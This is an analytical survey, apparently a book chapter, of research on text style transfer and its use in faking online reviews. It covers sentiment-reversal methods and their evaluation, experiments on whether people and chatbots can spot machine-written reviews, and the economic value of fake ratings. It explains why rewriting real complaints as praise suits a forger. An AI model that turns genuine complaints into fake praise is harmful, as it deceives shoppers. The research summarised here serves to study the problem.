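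Customers' star ratings give researchers sentiment labels for reviews without paying anyone to read them. In *Style Transfer from Non-Parallel Text by Cross-Alignment*, Shen, Lei and colleagues (2017) counted Yelp restaurant reviews with more than three stars as positive and those with fewer than three as negative, which gave them 350,000 positive and 250,000 negative sentences. They assumed that every sentence in a review had the sentiment of its rating, which they acknowledged was an oversimplification, since a sentence such as "we came on a Tuesday" has none. To reduce mislabelling, they dropped reviews of more than ten sentences. They also dropped sentences of more than 15 words. Other researchers adopted this dataset and prepared Amazon reviews in the same way, and sentiment transfer became one of the field's two most popular tests, alongside formality. The ready supply of labels thus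 led researchers with no interest in fraud to develop methods for turning negative reviews into positive ones.

### Separating content from style inside a network

Shen and colleagues used an auto-encoder, a pair of networks that learn to copy a sentence. The encoder, E, reads a sentence together with its style label and compresses it into a list of numbers, z. The generator, G, rebuilds the sentence from z and the label. Since the label already supplies the sentiment, z should need to hold only the content. To transfer a negative sentence, the system encodes it as negative and rebuilds it as positive:

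x′ = G(positive, E(x, negative))

Copying practice alone may not be enough, because traces of the complaint can remain in z and reappear in the output. The team therefore added a third network, a discriminator, which predicted from z whether the original sentence was positive or negative, and trained the encoder until those predictions failed.

Their better version applied the same idea to the output. One discriminator compared real positive sentences with negative ones that the system had made positive, and another did the reverse. The encoder and generator learned to minimize

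copying error − λ × (error of discriminator 1 + error of discriminator 2)

where λ sets how much the discriminators count. No individual sentence needs a partner under this scheme. The rewritten sentences only have to resemble, as a population, real sentences of the other kind.

A separately trained classifier found the intended sentiment in 78.4% of the sentences rewritten by Shen's system and 83.5% of those from a rival system, which used a sentiment classifier to guide its writing. But human judges found that only 41.5% of Shen's rewrites and 41.0% of the rival's reversed the original's sentiment and otherwise kept its meaning. The rival often got the sentiment right by writing an unrelated sentence. It turned praise for an appetizer into a complaint that somebody's boyfriend disliked the beans. Shen's system also lost content, changing "i love the ladies here!" to "i hate the doctor here!"

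### Deleting the words that carry the sentiment

Li, Jia and colleagues (2018), in *Delete, Retrieve, Generate*, thought the networks were doing more than the job required, since the sentiment of a sentence often sits in a few words. Their method finds those words by counting. For a phrase u and a sentiment v, it computes

s(u, v) = (count of u in sentences with sentiment v + λ) / (count of u in the other sentences + λ)

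where λ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If a phrase occurs 299 times in negative sentences and 9 times in positive ones, and λ is 1, its score is 300/10, or 30. Phrases that score above a chosen threshold count as markers of the sentiment.

The system first deletes the sentiment markers, so that "The chicken was delicious" becomes "The chicken was". It then searches the negative reviews for a sentence that is similar apart from its markers, and takes those markers. Sentences about chicken are more likely to supply "bland" than "rude". Finally, a network trained to rebuild sentences from the words left after deletion combines the two parts into a fluent sentence.

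Li and colleagues paid workers to rate 400 outputs from each system from 1 to 5 on grammar, preservation of content and intended sentiment. An output counted as a success if it scored 4 or 5 on all three. The table shows the average ratings on Yelp sentences.

| Method | Grammar | Content | Sentiment | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of Shen and colleagues | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 14% |
| Return a real review sentence of the opposite sentiment | 4.2 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 25% |
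| Swap the markers without smoothing | 3.0 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 21% |
| Delete, retrieve, generate | 3.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 29% |
| People rewriting by hand | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 75% |

Returning a sentence someone else had written worked better than the earlier network, which reflects the network's weakness more than the method's strength. The best system still failed on seven sentences in ten. Given a complaint about "really slow and lazy service", it produced "we got very nice place to sit down and we got some service".

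Sentences rewritten by hand gave some support to the idea behind the method. On Yelp, people changed 72% of the words that the program had marked as carrying sentiment and kept 61% of the unmarked words. Most of the unmarked words they changed were unimportant.

### Is sentiment a style?

A sentiment transfer system can turn "The food was cold" into "The food was hot" by replacing one word. By the usual standard the transfer has succeeded, because the sentence is still about the food's temperature and its sentiment has flipped. But the two sentences cannot both be true of the same plate. A change of formality, by contrast, can keep the claim the same. "Regrettably, the meal arrived at a low temperature" is stiff, but it is true whenever "The food was cold" is true.

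Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020), in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, conclude that changing sentiment is attribute transfer, not style transfer, and argue that a change of style must produce a paraphrase of the original. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in their survey *Text Style Transfer*, call it "arguable" whether sentiment is a style, but include it because nearly all the methods work on any labelled text, whether the labels are for sentiment, formality or political party. Mukherjee and Dušek use the change from "The food is tasteless" to "The food is delicious" as one of their basic examples of style transfer.

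The case for including sentiment is mainly practical. If a style is whatever separates two sets of text, sentiment qualifies, and a method that works on it may work on other labels too. But the reviewer's reaction is most of what readers want from a review, even though "delicious" reports a reaction more than a fact and two honest diners can disagree about the same dish. Krishna and colleagues have the more useful definition here, because it separates rewording from falsifying. If a program makes a customer's complaint more polite, the review still reflects her experience, but if it turns the complaint into praise, the review no longer reflects anyone's experience.

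Changing "good" to "amazing" in a review is a case in between, because it exaggerates the opinion without reversing it. Sentiment also depends on the subject, as "cold" is a complaint about soup and praise for beer. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that some linguists doubt style and meaning can be separated at all.

### Rewriting by paraphrase

Having defined style transfer as paraphrase, Krishna and colleagues built a system that worked by paraphrasing, using GPT-2. It has two parts:

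1. A general paraphraser rewrites a sentence in different words and a different order. This strips out most of the original style.
2. A second model, trained separately for each style, learns to reverse the process. It receives the plain paraphrases of, say, Shakespeare's lines and learns to restore the originals.

To put a tweet into Shakespeare's style, the system paraphrases the tweet and then runs the plain version through the Shakespeare model, so x′ = f_Shakespeare(f_paraphrase(x)). Each training pair consists of an original sentence and a paraphrase that the paraphraser generates, so nobody has to write the pairs.

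The first step removed much of the style. A classifier trained to recognize eleven kinds of text, including tweets, the Bible and James Joyce, identified 88.9% of the original sentences correctly but only 42.5% of their paraphrases. In a test on formality, human judges accepted 76% of the system's outputs as paraphrases of the originals, compared with 23% and 24% for two leading earlier systems, though its style accuracy was slightly lower than theirs.

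It still made factual mistakes, such as turning a machine made of "little straws of carbon" into a machine made of straw. In a review, such an error could make a true detail false even though nobody had asked for a change of meaning. Krishna and colleagues did not test sentiment, which their definition of style transfer excluded.

The approach is still used. *RT-SFT* (2026) removes a text's style by translating it into another language and back, then trains language models to rewrite the result in the target style.

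### Three measures and how they conflict

Researchers judge a rewritten text on three things:

- **Style accuracy** is the share of outputs that a separately trained classifier assigns to the target style.
- **Content preservation** is usually the overlap in words between the output and the original, or the closeness of the lists of numbers by which a network represents their meanings.
- **Fluency** is usually how predictable a language model finds the output, or whether a classifier accepts its grammar.

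"The food was hot" would score well on all of these measures. A classifier trained on restaurant reviews would probably label it positive, three of its four words come from the original, and it is grammatical. None of the measures tests whether the new sentence is true, so a high score for content preservation in sentiment transfer means only that the subject has stayed the same.

Each measure also has technical faults. Li and colleagues found that on Amazon reviews the classifier's scores did not correlate with human ratings of sentiment. Some kinds of product get almost all good or almost all bad reviews, so the classifier had partly learned to recognize products. Word overlap penalizes good paraphrases, and a language model can give high fluency scores to unnatural sentences made of common words.

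Style accuracy also tends to conflict with content preservation. Hu and colleagues ran 19 systems on the same Yelp data and found that none was best on every measure. One system reached 91.2% style accuracy but scored only 7.6 out of 100 for overlap with the original, while another had 79.0% accuracy and an overlap of 58.3. Human judges rated the first system's content preservation 2.27 out of 5 and the second's 3.59. When Hu and colleagues varied the settings of three systems, content preservation fell as style accuracy rose. They suggest that style and content are entangled in language itself. Most people love pizza, for instance, so a network that learns from reviews will associate the word "pizza" with praise and may remove it along with the praise.

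A system that barely changes its input can therefore score well on preserving meaning. A model in *Casual as an Anchor* (2026), a study of formality, scored 0.875 out of 1 on that measure, but its style accuracy fell as low as 0.29 because it mostly left sentences unchanged. Training it on a different dataset raised its style accuracy to 0.46.

Averaging the measures does not solve the problem. Krishna and colleagues built a sham system that either copied its input or returned a random sentence in the target style. Imagine that it does each for half of a test set. The copies preserve content perfectly and fail on style, and the random sentences do the opposite, so both averages come out at around 50% although the system has not transferred a single sentence. On the formality data, the sham system had a combined score of 58.9, ahead of two leading systems at 58.7 and 58.5. The remedy was to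 multiply the three scores for each sentence before averaging:

J = average over all sentences x of [style(x) × similarity(x) × fluency(x)]

A sentence that fails on style or fluency now scores zero. The sham system dropped to 7.3, and the other two to 20.0 and 18.6. Only three of the 23 earlier papers that Krishna and colleagues examined had scored their systems sentence by sentence in this way, so many of the success rates from the field's first years are hard to interpret.

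### Instructing a language model

Until about 2020, each new style needed its own training data and usually its own model. *Prompt-and-Rerank* (2022) describes the later approach, in which a user states the desired style in ordinary language and a general-purpose model rewrites the text without further training. Earlier work on this approach used models with more than 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. *Prompt-and-Rerank* did it with much smaller models by having them write several versions and picking the best.

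*Are Large Language Models Actually Good at Text Style Transfer?* (Mukherjee, Ojha and Dušek, 2024) measured how well such instructions work for sentiment. It tested GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and a range of free models. GPT-3.5 produced the intended sentiment in 93.4% of English sentences with an instruction alone, and in 95.1% when also given a few examples. The classifier used for scoring was only 93.4% accurate on English, so it could register little further improvement.

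Human judges also rated 50 outputs from the best systems. GPT-3.5, given only an instruction, averaged 4.66 out of 5 for sentiment, 4.96 for content and 4.92 for fluency. An earlier system built for the task averaged 4.22, 4.94 and 4.60. The best system of Li and colleagues in 2018 scored 4.0, 3.7 and 3.3. Li and colleagues caution that judges rate outputs relative to others in the same batch, so the two studies' ratings are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large. The 2024 sample was small, and GPT-3.5 did less well in Hindi and Bengali, with style accuracy of 80% to 90%.

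The free models still struggled to change a sentence's style while preserving its content. One changed the sentiment of 86% of sentences but drifted from their meaning, while another stayed closer to the originals but changed the sentiment of only 38%. Further training on a few hundred examples brought most of the models to GPT-3.5's level.

One model in the study, a version of Meta's Llama 3 trained to follow instructions, refused to rewrite offensive sentences as clean ones because the input contained offensive material, but it did reverse the sentiment of reviews. A request to make a sentence positive looks harmless, and the model has no information about whether the person asking ever ate the food.

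Later work went beyond switching reviews between positive and negative. Gu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity*, rewrote Yelp reviews to match any of the five star ratings. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite reviews at different levels, kept the versions that a classifier placed at the right level, and trained a smaller model on them. A second round of training rewarded it for hitting the requested rating, using words typical of that rating, and staying close to the original. Its rewrites missed the requested rating by about 27% less than those of GPT-4o-mini, which was given only an instruction. So in early 2026, special training could still beat a plain instruction at fine adjustments, at least when the general model was small.

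Imitating a particular person is harder. Yang and Carpuat (2025), in *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer*, report that language models rewrite well in many styles, but that matching the style of a given sample remains an open challenge. In *HyperStyler* (2026), human judges compared each rewritten text with its source and picked the one closer to a target author's style. They chose the rewrite by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 only 47% of the time, so its rewrites sounded no more like the author than the source did. They chose a specialized system's rewrite 61% of the time, and saw almost no difference in how well the two systems kept the meaning.

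### The warnings

In their survey, Hu and colleagues warned that fraudulent sellers could turn negative reviews of their own products into fake positive ones and create negative views of their competitors. They also mentioned documents forged in another person's style and large numbers of social media accounts that each argue in a different voice. Four years later, Mukherjee, Lango and colleagues repeated the warning about sellers who change the sentiment of reviews, and added that style transfer could make fake text match the way a particular group of users communicates.

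When a seller uses style transfer to rewrite a bad review as a positive one, the original stays on the site and the rewritten copy appears as a new review from another account. The seller could instead generate a new review from scratch, so the warning matters only if rewriting has some advantage over generation.

A rewritten review has the advantage of starting with accurate details, such as those of a menu or a staircase, because the original reviewer was there. Reviews by Ott's paid writers and the Chicago network tended to lack such detail.

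Rewriting real reviews also gives a forger variety, which Juuti and colleagues had to force their translation system to produce. The forger starts with as many voices as there were customers, and can multiply them. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) rewrote each of ten one-sentence restaurant reviews in 100 styles. On average the rewrites kept the restaurant, the dish, the taste and the sentiment, although some had errors in grammar or meaning. The experiment had a legitimate aim, to measure the effect of wording separately from that of content, but it needed the same kind of varied rewrites that a forger does. Imitating one particular author is difficult, but that matters little here, since fake customers only have to sound different from one another.

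Both advantages have limits. Twenty rewrites of one review will all mention the same broken lift, so comparing the content of reviews, as Gröndahl and Asokan recommended, might still expose them. Details are also hard to keep when the sentiment changes. A complaint about cold soup easily becomes praise for hot soup, but a three-week argument over a refund has no obvious positive version. And if a forger moves a real review to a different hotel, its best details become false.

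### Could it be done, and has anyone done it?

When Hu and colleagues first gave their warning, the systems they surveyed could barely have carried out the fraud. Those systems handled single sentences, many under 15 words, and often lost the content. If each sentence succeeded 29% of the time, as in the best Yelp result of 2018, and the successes were independent, a five-sentence review would come out right about once in 500 attempts. A forger could pick the best outputs and correct the rest, but writing the review by hand would have been quicker.

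That objection is much weaker now that general-purpose models have taken over, because they keep the content and write fluently. How faithfully they rewrite whole reviews is less certain, because the human ratings from 2024 cover single sentences and the usual measures do not suit longer texts. According to *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025), these measures miss features such as argument structure or story coherence, and some agree only weakly with human judgment.

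Neither survey cites a case of a seller using style transfer on reviews. This is weak evidence that it does not happen, since a successful rewrite would look like an ordinary review, and a site that caught one might not know how it was made. The reviews that Yelp filtered out in 2025 for signs of machine writing do not show whether sellers use style transfer, because generated, rewritten and polished reviews can all have such signs. People do seem to have reused other people's reviews, since some of the copied Amazon reviews that Jindal and Liu found had appeared under different names. Anyone whose copies a site keeps removing has an obvious reason to rewrite them, but that does not show that anyone has done so.

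### Honest uses and proposed safeguards

Most uses of style transfer are unrelated to fraud. Mukherjee, Lango and colleagues describe writing assistants that make a complaint sound more objective, tools that rewrite medical language in plain words, and programs that suggest a civil version of an offensive message before the user posts it. Style transfer can also disguise the writing style of whistleblowers and dissidents. In one trial, software that helped people reply to others in distress raised the empathy of the conversations by almost 20%.

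Nearly all these uses require preserving the meaning, but sentiment transfer in the strict sense changes it. Krishna and colleagues cite criticism that changing attributes such as sentiment has few real applications. Mukherjee, Lango and colleagues disagree, and see great potential in customer service, marketing and news. But their examples, such as a more neutral reply to an angry customer or a better balanced news report, mostly adjust a text's tone without changing its verdict. Apart from research, there seem to be few honest reasons to turn a customer's complaint into praise. Sentiment transfer is the form of style transfer most useful for fake reviews, and the field has used it as a standard test largely because star ratings made the data free.

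Hu and colleagues propose that companies and research institutes set up ethics review boards that include artificial intelligence experts to examine style transfer projects before, during and after the work. Mukherjee, Lango and colleagues recommend a similar review process. They think researchers should state the risks openly and look for ways to deal with them without abandoning the tools.

Such review boards might have led researchers to choose a different standard test, but they could do little about fraud now, because a seller who wants to reverse a review can use a general-purpose chatbot instead of a style transfer system. A review board at a chatbot company could consider this use, but it would face the same difficulty as the model that reversed reviews without refusing, since an honest request to reword a review can be identical to a dishonest one.

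## Can readers tell? Tests since chatbots arrived (2022 to 2026)

The teams that built the review generators of 2016 to 2019 had to collect real reviews and train a model on them. Users of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, can skip both steps. They type a request in ordinary words and get a review in any of dozens of languages. ChatGPT can write a review from scratch or reword one that the user pastes in.

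The cost of generating text also fell. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) lists the prices OpenAI charged developers. In March 2023, a version of GPT-3.5 cost 0.2 cents per 1,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By July 2024, a better model, GPT-4o mini, generated text for 0.06 cents per 1,000 tokens. At that price, a dollar buys about 12,000 reviews of 100 words, compared with at most one from a human writer before.

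Readers did poorly at spotting reviews from the generators of 2017 and 2019. Since 2022, several researchers have tested whether readers can recognize reviews written by chatbots.

### Restaurant reviews by GPT-4

Kovács (2024), in *The Turing test of online reviews*, applied Alan Turing's idea of judging a machine by whether people can tell its answers from a person's. He used Yelp restaurant reviews from 2019, before customers had chatbots to write for them, so he could be confident that people had written the reviews.

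In the first experiment, GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, reworded real reviews. Such Science's *AI-Generated Reviews Fool Humans and Detectors, Threatening Trust in Online Platforms* reprints one pair. In the original, a customer complains that a bar's DJ played music over a university team's game, and seems to describe the bar's owner as a former student of the university. GPT-4's version keeps the DJ and the game but makes the customer the former student.

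The 151 participants were right about half the time, even though Kovács offered a bonus for classifying 16 of 20 reviews correctly. Six people earned it, according to the Association of American Universities' *AI Can Write a More Believable Restaurant Review Than a Human Can*. A random guesser would earn the bonus about once in 170 attempts, so 151 guessers would produce about one winner. Six winners suggest that a few readers had some skill or relied on a cue that happened to work.

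In the second experiment, GPT-4 wrote new reviews of 100 restaurants without reusing the wording of real ones, and 150 other people rated each review on a five-point scale from "most likely human" to "most likely AI". Yale Alumni Magazine's *AI gives itself five stars* reports that they took 64% of the generated reviews for human writing, but only 53% of the real ones. Readers who saw no difference would have given similar answers for both kinds, so these readers were responding to something in the text but drawing the wrong conclusion from it.

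Kovács also ran 102 of the reviews through Copyleaks, a commercial detector of machine writing, which labelled all of them human. He then asked GPT-4 itself to rate how likely each review was to be machine-written, on a scale from 0 to 100. Most of its ratings fell between 10 and 20 for both human and machine-written reviews. This was a small test of one commercial product and one chatbot.

Fröhnel, Santelmann and Zarnekow (2025), in *Genuine or Fake?*, had 151 consumers make 906 judgements, of which 53.2% were correct. If the judgements were independent, that is just short of a statistically significant difference from guessing by the usual standard. The participants did especially badly on machine-written negative reviews.

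### Fifty Amazon reviews, 288 readers and seven chatbots

The most detailed comparison of people and chatbots is by Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*. They drew 25 real reviews at random from a sample of 1,000 in Amazon's home and kitchen category. They then told OpenAI's o1 model to write 25 fake ones from product descriptions, imitating how customers write. Kovács's first experiment, by contrast, used rewritten reviews.

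The researchers recruited 300 British adults, chosen to match the population by age, sex and ethnicity, and kept the 288 who gave complete answers. Each person saw all 50 reviews in random order next to the product information, marked each one "real" or "fake", and stated how confident they were. Nothing in the instructions indicated that half were fake.

The readers in Meng's test were right 50.8% of the time. They judged 65.8% of the real reviews and 64.2% of the fakes to be real. When readers in 2017 called a review fake, they were right far more often than chance, but Meng's readers were right barely more often than chance when they did so.

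The readers' average confidence was 67 out of 100, and the more confident readers were no more accurate than the others. Accuracy rose slightly over the first 35 reviews and then levelled off at about 51.5%, while confidence fell. Younger people did slightly better, as in Kovács's experiments, but age explained only about 2% of the variation in scores. Familiarity with chatbots made no difference.

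Meng and colleagues then gave the same 50 reviews to seven chatbots from OpenAI, Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, three times each.

| Judge | Real reviews called real | Fakes called fake | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 288 readers | 65.8% | 35.8% | 50.8% |
| ChatGPT o1 | 100% | 1.3% | 50.0% |
| Grok 3 | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 89.3% | 9.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 84.0% | 9.3% | 48.0% |
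| Qwen2.5-Max | 86.7% | 8.0% | 48.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.7% | 30.7% | 38.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 80.0% | 6.7% | 35.6% |

Since half the reviews were fake, accuracy should be the average of the two columns before it. Most rows fit to within a few points, and the small gaps may come from how the researchers combined the three runs. Gemma's row does not fit, because its two figures average about 43%.

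The chatbots detected about 9% of the fakes on average, and DeepSeek-R1 made nearly half of the correct detections. The model that had generated the fakes, o1, detected one in 75 attempts.

Readers in the study by Meng and colleagues caught 36% of the fake reviews but also called 34% of the real ones fake. The paper concludes from the 36% that human intuition worked better than the chatbots, but anyone who calls more reviews fake will catch more fakes, with or without skill. Apart from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma, the chatbots were about as accurate as the readers and differed mainly in how readily they flagged a review.

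### Distrust of praise, and chatbots that flag almost nothing

Meng and colleagues examined which reviews each group got wrong. The more stars a real review gave, the less often readers recognized it as real (a correlation of −0.72, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). Readers also spotted fake reviews more often when the reviews gave more stars (+0.75). Both results follow if people treat high praise as a sign of fakery, which the researchers call **scepticism bias**.

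The name could mislead, because these readers still took most reviews for real. *The Illusion of Authenticity in Online Reviews* reports five experiments in which participants tended to judge reviews real, but less so for positive reviews than for negative ones. The proposed reason is that readers automatically imagine why someone might lie, and sellers have an obvious motive to praise themselves. Fröhnel's result on negative reviews fits this too.

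Distrusting praise lowered readers' scores in Meng's test because the real reviews had a higher average rating than the fakes, 4.4 stars against 3.9. The same habit is sensible on a site where sellers mostly buy favourable reviews. The test also scored readers on whether they could tell human from machine writing, although they were told to imagine flagging "suspicious fake reviews" for Amazon. If a person had been paid to write one of the 25 "real" reviews, a reader who called it fake would have been marked wrong.

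The second tendency, **veracity bias**, is to label nearly all reviews real. Meng and colleagues attribute it to all seven chatbots, but DeepSeek-R1 is an exception. It labelled 39% of the real reviews and 69% of the fakes as real. Reversing its answers would have given about 65% accuracy, though with only 50 reviews some of that may be chance.

Unlike Grok, the other six chatbots varied their answers, and they also tended to judge longer reviews to be real. This made them more accurate on longer real reviews and less accurate on longer fakes. Meng and colleagues suggest that the bias arises because people wrote most of the text the models learned from, which makes "human" the safer answer, but they did not test this explanation. On a site where 2% of reviews were fake, calling every review real, as Grok did, would be right 98% of the time but would catch no fakes.

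### "Indistinguishable to humans and machines"

The subtitle of the paper by Meng and colleagues describes fake reviews in these words. The claim about people is well supported for these 50 reviews, since 288 readers made 14,400 judgements. It is less secure for reviews in general, because the fakes were only 25 texts about household goods, all from one model. Testing more people would narrow the uncertainty about these 25 fakes but would not show how well people detect others.

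The two sets also differed in length, with the fakes averaging 66 words and the real reviews 36. Meng and colleagues found that the difference was not statistically significant, but a test on 25 reviews of each kind can miss a large difference.

The claim about machines is much too broad, because all seven were general-purpose chatbots from early 2025 that received one standard instruction and no examples. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that such models can be sensitive to how a question is worded. Detectors trained on examples of machine writing, such as the one by Schäfer and colleagues, have done far better on the kind of text they learned from. The chatbots' failure shows that, at least in 2025, a site could not simply ask ChatGPT which of its reviews ChatGPT wrote.

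Stronger models have since replaced all seven. There is little reason to expect readers to spot the new models' reviews more easily, but the models may be better at detecting fake reviews. The study's 2025 scores for chatbots as detectors are therefore the part most likely to be out of date.

### Why some studies find a difference

Lerman and colleagues say that research on whether anyone can detect AI-written reviews has had mixed results. They say this is partly because studies differ in their data, labels and test settings, and often use reviews that the researchers generated themselves.

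*AI vs. Human Travel Reviews*, a student project, reached a conflicting result. It showed 76 people five pairs of Airbnb reviews, each with one real and one machine-written review. In four of the pairs, participants found the real review more human-like. Comparing two texts side by side is easier than judging one alone, although it did not help readers spot GPT-2's fakes in 2019. With only five pairs, one or two clumsy machine reviews could also decide the outcome.

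Another possible reason is how hard the forger tries. Kovács and Meng's team both told their models to write like ordinary customers. Knight, Bart and Yang (2025), in *Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content*, instead used 50 reviews posted on Yelp, choosing 25 that ZeroGPT, a detector of machine writing, had flagged and 25 that it had not. Each of 286 people read six of the 50. Readers were 6.8 percentage points more likely to judge a flagged review mostly machine-written, compared with an equivalent gap of 1.6 points in Meng's test. But nobody knows who wrote the Yelp reviews, and readers and ZeroGPT may have reacted to the same stilted style, which some people have without a chatbot's help.

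Readers can also miss differences between machine-written and human reviews. According to theHRDIRECTOR's *What if we can't tell the difference*, Wen and Laporte found that ChatGPT's reviews were more positive, less detailed and more likely to contain false information than human ones, yet customers had difficulty telling them apart. A tendency across hundreds of reviews is hard to see in one, and a shopper who has never used the product cannot check the details.

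Little is known about whether training would help readers spot fakes. Meng's readers got no feedback, and their small improvement soon stopped. Juuti's participants in 2018 practised on labelled examples first but still missed most of the fakes from the translation system. Meng and colleagues also point out that forgers can read any published guidelines for spotting fakes.

Shopping differs from all these experiments. Walther, Watson and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 online shoppers in Germany and the Netherlands for *A grounded theory of how consumers determine the veracity*. The shoppers first scanned reviews for relevance and only then considered whether to believe them. A test that tells people to look for fakes makes them more suspicious than usual, so it may overstate how many they would catch while shopping. It may also understate that number, because shoppers can check the reviewer's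 profile and the seller's reputation. Interviews with 25 people cannot establish which effect is larger.

### Whether readers trust a machine's review less

If readers cannot recognize a machine's wording, it should affect their trust only when someone tells them about it. In the first of their three experiments, Knight and colleagues tested the effect of the wording separately from the effect of the label. They took 25 Yelp reviews that ZeroGPT had not flagged and had ChatGPT reword each one. Then 292 people read two reviews each, with a label naming either the customer or ChatGPT as the writer. The label was false in two of the four combinations. Readers rated the reviews from 1 to 7, and the table shows how the ratings differed from those for a customer's review with a correct label.

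| Label readers saw | Who worded the review | Authenticity | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | ChatGPT | −0.13 | +0.14 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | −1.77 | −0.64 |
| ChatGPT | Customer | −2.53 | −1.54 |

The differences in the top row are small enough to be due to chance. Readers who thought a customer had written the review rated ChatGPT's wording as highly as the customer's own. The label alone lowered a review's authenticity rating by about two points.

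Knight and colleagues conclude that whether the wording actually came from a machine had no effect, but this holds only for reviews that readers attributed to a customer. When reviews were labelled as ChatGPT's, text written by customers scored lower than text written by ChatGPT. Perhaps a personal anecdote seems more dishonest when readers believe a program made it up.

The second experiment tested why the label lowers ratings. Its 587 participants read only reviews that ZeroGPT had not flagged, and were told that the customer had written each review, that the customer had written it and ChatGPT had edited it, or that ChatGPT had written it. Half were also told that the review was based on a "verified in-person experience". Without that assurance, the ChatGPT label lowered authenticity ratings by 1.35 points and the editing label lowered them by 0.71. With it, the drops were about 0.3 points,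 and ratings of usefulness and persuasiveness did not fall significantly.

So readers objected mostly because they suspected that nobody had eaten the meal, and they cared less about who had chosen the words. The effect of verification is probably somewhat overstated, however, because Knight and colleagues, as preregistered, excluded answers from people who saw the assurance but did not believe it. This seems to have removed about 15% of the judgements in the verified groups.

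The effects are smaller outside the laboratory. Knight and colleagues collected reviews of 3,082 San Francisco restaurants from January 2022 to August 2023 and compared the same Yelp reviewers before and after ChatGPT's release. Those whose reviews ZeroGPT flagged more often afterwards received fewer "useful" votes. An increase of one standard deviation in flagged writing was associated with a drop of 0.065 standard deviations in votes. A similar comparison on Amazon, with far fewer reviewers, was inconclusive. Knight and colleagues identified Yelp reviewers only by first name, last initial and town, so they may have mistaken different people for the same reviewer.

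The whole drop on Yelp came from reviewers without the site's "Elite" badge, which Yelp's staff award each year to active reviewers. Knight and colleagues recommend such badges to reassure readers. But in ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?*, Kay Dean, a former federal investigator who runs a watchdog group, says fraudsters seek the Elite badge to make their profiles look more realistic. In the same article, Spero of Pangram Labs, a company that detects machine writing, says many AI-generated Yelp reviews seemed to come from people trying to earn the badge.

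Research on other kinds of text gives mixed results on AI labels. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust. It also describes a "Replicant Effect", in which people distrust AI writing where they believe that some of the text is machine-written and some is not, as on review sites. However, *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and Yang, who put an AI label on both machine-made misinformation and human writing. The label had no significant effect on how accurate or credible people found the text. The results may differ because a factual claim can be true whoever writes it, while a review is worth little if nobody had the experience it describes, but no experiment here compared the two directly.

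As with the reviews themselves, consumers generally could not recognize AI-written company replies unless someone told them, according to Walton College's *Should Businesses Use AI to Respond to Online Reviews?* Once told, they objected more to the use of AI than to what the reply said.

Kovács expected people to start doubting reviews once they knew how cheaply a model could write them. By early 2026 there was no clear sign of this in the United States. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports a January survey of more than 1,000 American consumers in which 84% said they trusted online product reviews and 33% said they trusted them more than they had two years earlier. Omnisend, a company that sells marketing software, paid for the survey, and stated trust is a poor predictor of how people act on a particular review. Still, readers who cannot identify machine-written reviews have little direct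 experience to make them suspicious.

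## How common machine-written reviews are and what fake reviews cost (2011 to 2026)

Shoppers who believe a fake review respond to it as they would to a real one, so economists have started by asking what a good rating of any kind is worth to a business. Much of their evidence dates from before chatbots, when people wrote nearly all fake reviews.

### What a star is worth

Good restaurants tend to have both high ratings and many customers, so comparing well-rated restaurants with badly rated ones cannot show whether the rating itself brings people in. *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* (Luca, 2011) solved this problem using Yelp's practice at the time of rounding each restaurant's average rating to the nearest half star. A restaurant averaging 3.24 showed three stars and one averaging 3.26 showed three and a half, although customers had rated them almost equally. If revenue jumps at 3.25,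 the displayed stars are the likely cause.

Luca matched Yelp ratings with revenue records from Washington State and found that one more star raised a restaurant's revenue by 5 to 9%. Ratings affected only independent restaurants, presumably because diners already know what a chain serves. Customers responded more strongly to ratings based on more reviews or on reviewers with Yelp's "Elite" badge.

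Cheating is especially tempting for small businesses because a few fake reviews can change their displayed rating. Yelp would have shown a restaurant with 40 reviews averaging 3.2 stars as having three stars. Two fake five-star reviews would raise the average to 3.29 and the displayed rating to three and a half. If that half star is worth half of Luca's estimate for a full star, a restaurant with sales of $1 million a year would gain $25,000 to $45,000 by spending a few dollars. A restaurant with 400 reviews and the same average would need twelve fakes to raise its displayed rating by half a star.

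Luca and Zervas studied the reviews that Yelp's filter had removed, which made up about 16% of restaurant reviews and were more extreme than the rest in both directions. Restaurants were more likely to cheat when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones, and chains were less likely to. Restaurants that faced more competition received more fake negative reviews. Yelp's filter makes mistakes, but they also studied businesses that Yelp had caught trying to buy reviews, and those cases supported their main results.

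### Buying five stars on Facebook

He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022) found a more direct way to identify sellers who buy fake reviews. Amazon sellers recruit reviewers in private Facebook groups, where they offer a refund, sometimes with a commission, to anyone who buys the product and leaves five stars. The three economists collected these offers by hand and followed the products' reviews, ratings and sales ranks on Amazon. Because the offers identified the products, the economists didn't have to judge individual reviews. The reviewers had handled the product, but their reviews were still fake because the seller required five stars for the refund.

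Their results appear in an article published by the American Association for Physician Leadership. Soon after sellers started buying reviews, the average number of reviews per week doubled from five to ten, and the products' sales ranks improved by an average of 12.5%. A sales rank is a position among competing products, so sales did not necessarily rise by 12.5%. Sellers may also advertise or cut prices while they buy reviews. To separate these effects, the economists used a short period in which Amazon changed its review policy, and concluded that the manipulation itself had a large effect on sales.

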